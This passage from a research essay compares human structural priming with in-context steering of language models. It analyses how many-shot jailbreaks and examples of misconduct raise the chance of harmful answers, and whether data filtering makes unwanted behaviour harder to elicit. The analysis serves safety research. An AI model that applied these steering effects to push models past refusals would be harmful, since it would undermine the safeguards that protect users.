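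The same update is also a form of learning from error. The learner's estimate for the rare structure starts at 0.10, so when a rare case appears, the error is 0.90. The new estimate is 11/101, or about 0.109, which is the old estimate plus 1/101 of the error. This fraction shrinks as the learner counts more cases. A learner that always corrects a fixed fraction of its error would also show a larger effect of rare primes, so finding that effect alone doesn't distinguish it from a counting learner.

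Changing the amount of earlier experience can tell them apart. The table shows how much one more case changes the log odds of that case's structure for a learner who counts cases.

| Earlier cases | One more rare case | One more common case |
|---|---|---|
| 90 common, 10 rare | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 900 common, 100 rare | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Both rows have the same proportions, so a learner with a fixed step would change by the same amount in each. A learner that counts would change about a tenth as much in the second row as in the first. A fixed step also gives recent examples more weight, while counting ignores order. Dai and Patel's finding that models favour the most recent examples fits the fixed step better, although models might also favour them because they attend less to distant text.

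Counting also differs from weighing a few fixed possibilities, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. In that example, a sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor however low they started, so b and γ stay separate and the log odds show no inverse frequency effect.

The difference could matter a lot to a developer. Suppose data filtering cuts the share of a bad behaviour from 10% to 1%. If each example triples the odds, the number of examples needed to reach even odds rises from two to just over four. If the model instead counts examples, starting from a prior worth 100 cases, the number rises only from 80 to 98, because the first few examples multiply the odds by much more when the behaviour is rarer. In that case, filtering would make the behaviour much less common in normal use but only slightly harder to bring out with a long prompt.

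The 100 cases must represent how firm the model's expectation is in the current context, which could vary with the prompt and with post-training. They can't be a literal count from the corpus to which a real model adds the examples in its prompt, because 64 examples would be negligible beside millions of documents.

### Three predictions for steering

If priming is a good model of steering, each example of behaviour that is rare in the corpus should have a larger effect. The evidence is mixed, and some of it depends on the scale of measurement. Anthropic found that post-training raised the many-shot curve without changing its slope when both axes were logarithmic. Suppose that going from four shots to 16 raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 in one model. In a second model with the same slope, the same increase in shots could raise the probability from 1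 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. The 12 extra examples multiply the probability by 100 in the first model and by 10,000 in the second. This is an inverse frequency effect, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism, since any two curves that start at different heights and both end near certainty must show one.

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts no inverse frequency effect. It adds b to the evidence term, so examples have the same effect on the log odds however rare the behaviour was at the start. The formula fitted their data closely, but they varied the starting point with activation steering, not by changing the corpus. The vectors extracted by Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding a vector may leave out exactly the part of in-context learning that would produce an inverse frequency effect.

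Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training is also inconclusive. Priming predicts that examples of an unwanted behaviour should have more effect after post-training has made that behaviour rarer, but examples of compliance with harmful requests did not have more effect.

Measuring the many-shot curves of Tice and colleagues' four base models would be a better test. If steering works like priming, each example of misconduct should move the log odds most in the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, which gave misconduct the lowest probability, rather than in the one trained on detailed accounts of misbehaving AI.

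The second prediction, that effects accumulate, has the most support. More primes have a larger effect in both people and models, and more shots usually make jailbreaking more effective. In exceptions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-OSS 20B, post-training may be overriding this general tendency. But accumulation is weak evidence for priming in particular, because almost every account of in-context learning predicts it.

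If steering works like priming, shared wording should also strengthen it. Shared words have a large effect on priming in models, but the steering experiments have mostly varied the number or subject of the examples rather than their wording. Arike and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect evidence, because its random strings could affect an agent only through copying, and agents did copy them. But examples of harmful financial advice also led Gemini to give bad advice about loneliness, even though the examples and the question shared few words. This looks more like priming without shared words, or like a change of persona.

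To measure the effect of wording, researchers could write two sets of examples of the same misconduct, one sharing verbs and sentence openings with the test questions and one avoiding them. They could then put a few pages of neutral text between the examples and the question to see whether any advantage from shared wording fades. It would fade within a few sentences in people, but it might persist in a model because the original words are still in the context.

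### Where the comparison breaks down

The two structures in a priming experiment have the same meaning. A speaker who switches from "gave the waiter a spoon" to "gave a spoon to the waiter" still believes the waiter got the spoon, and has no reason to resist the switch, while steering changes what a model does, often against its training. Priming experiments have no equivalent of a refusal, and theories of priming don't address how much evidence it should take to overcome one.

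Post-training complicates the comparison between people and models even for grammar. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared people's replies in conversation with those of models. Every post-trained model reused more of the other speaker's grammar than people did, while about half of the base models were no different from people. But the post-trained models' replies also shared a lot of grammar with an unrelated prime, and replacing it with the real one added less overlap than it did for base models. The base models were therefore more susceptible by the definition used for steering, which measures a change, although total overlap alone would suggest the opposite.

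In people, one prime raises the use of a structure only from 50% to 63%, while a long prompt can make a rare behaviour almost certain in a language model. This difference is not necessarily a serious objection to comparing the two, because small effects can add up. The human effect multiplies the odds by about 1.67, which adds 0.51 to the log odds. If a model started at log odds of −6 and every example added that much, it would reach even odds after 12 examples. With the kind of diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues use, and α at 0.5, it would need about 137. Many-shot jailbreaks have needed between a handful of examples and a few hundred. The starting value of −6 is invented, and nobody has shown that human priming accumulates in this way, so the calculation shows only that a long prompt can have a strong effect without each example having one.

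People also learn in ways that models in a conversation may not. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and two models judged sentences in an artificial language. People quickly learned the word order, and those who saw frequent examples gradually improved at a harder rule about which words go together. GPT-4o and o3-mini did not improve, and o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. This is weak evidence about current models, because both models are old and the rejections may reflect how o3-mini understood the task more than an inability to learn.

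People can still show the effects of priming a week later, even if they don't remember the sentences that primed them, whereas a model starts a new conversation with the same weights as before and no trace of the old prompt. Within a conversation, however, people soon forget the exact words they heard, while a model can draw on every earlier token still in its context.

This persistence matters most for agents with long records. Ding gave nine models short statements followed by corrections, such as a meeting on Thursday that was then moved to Monday. In eight of them, the odds of predicting the withdrawn value after the correction were about 2 to 10 times as high as when the same value described something else in the prompt. An agent that has inherited a record of bad decisions may likewise still be influenced by them after being told they were mistakes. Deleting the old decisions from its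 context should work better than correcting them, although Ding tested single facts, not goals.
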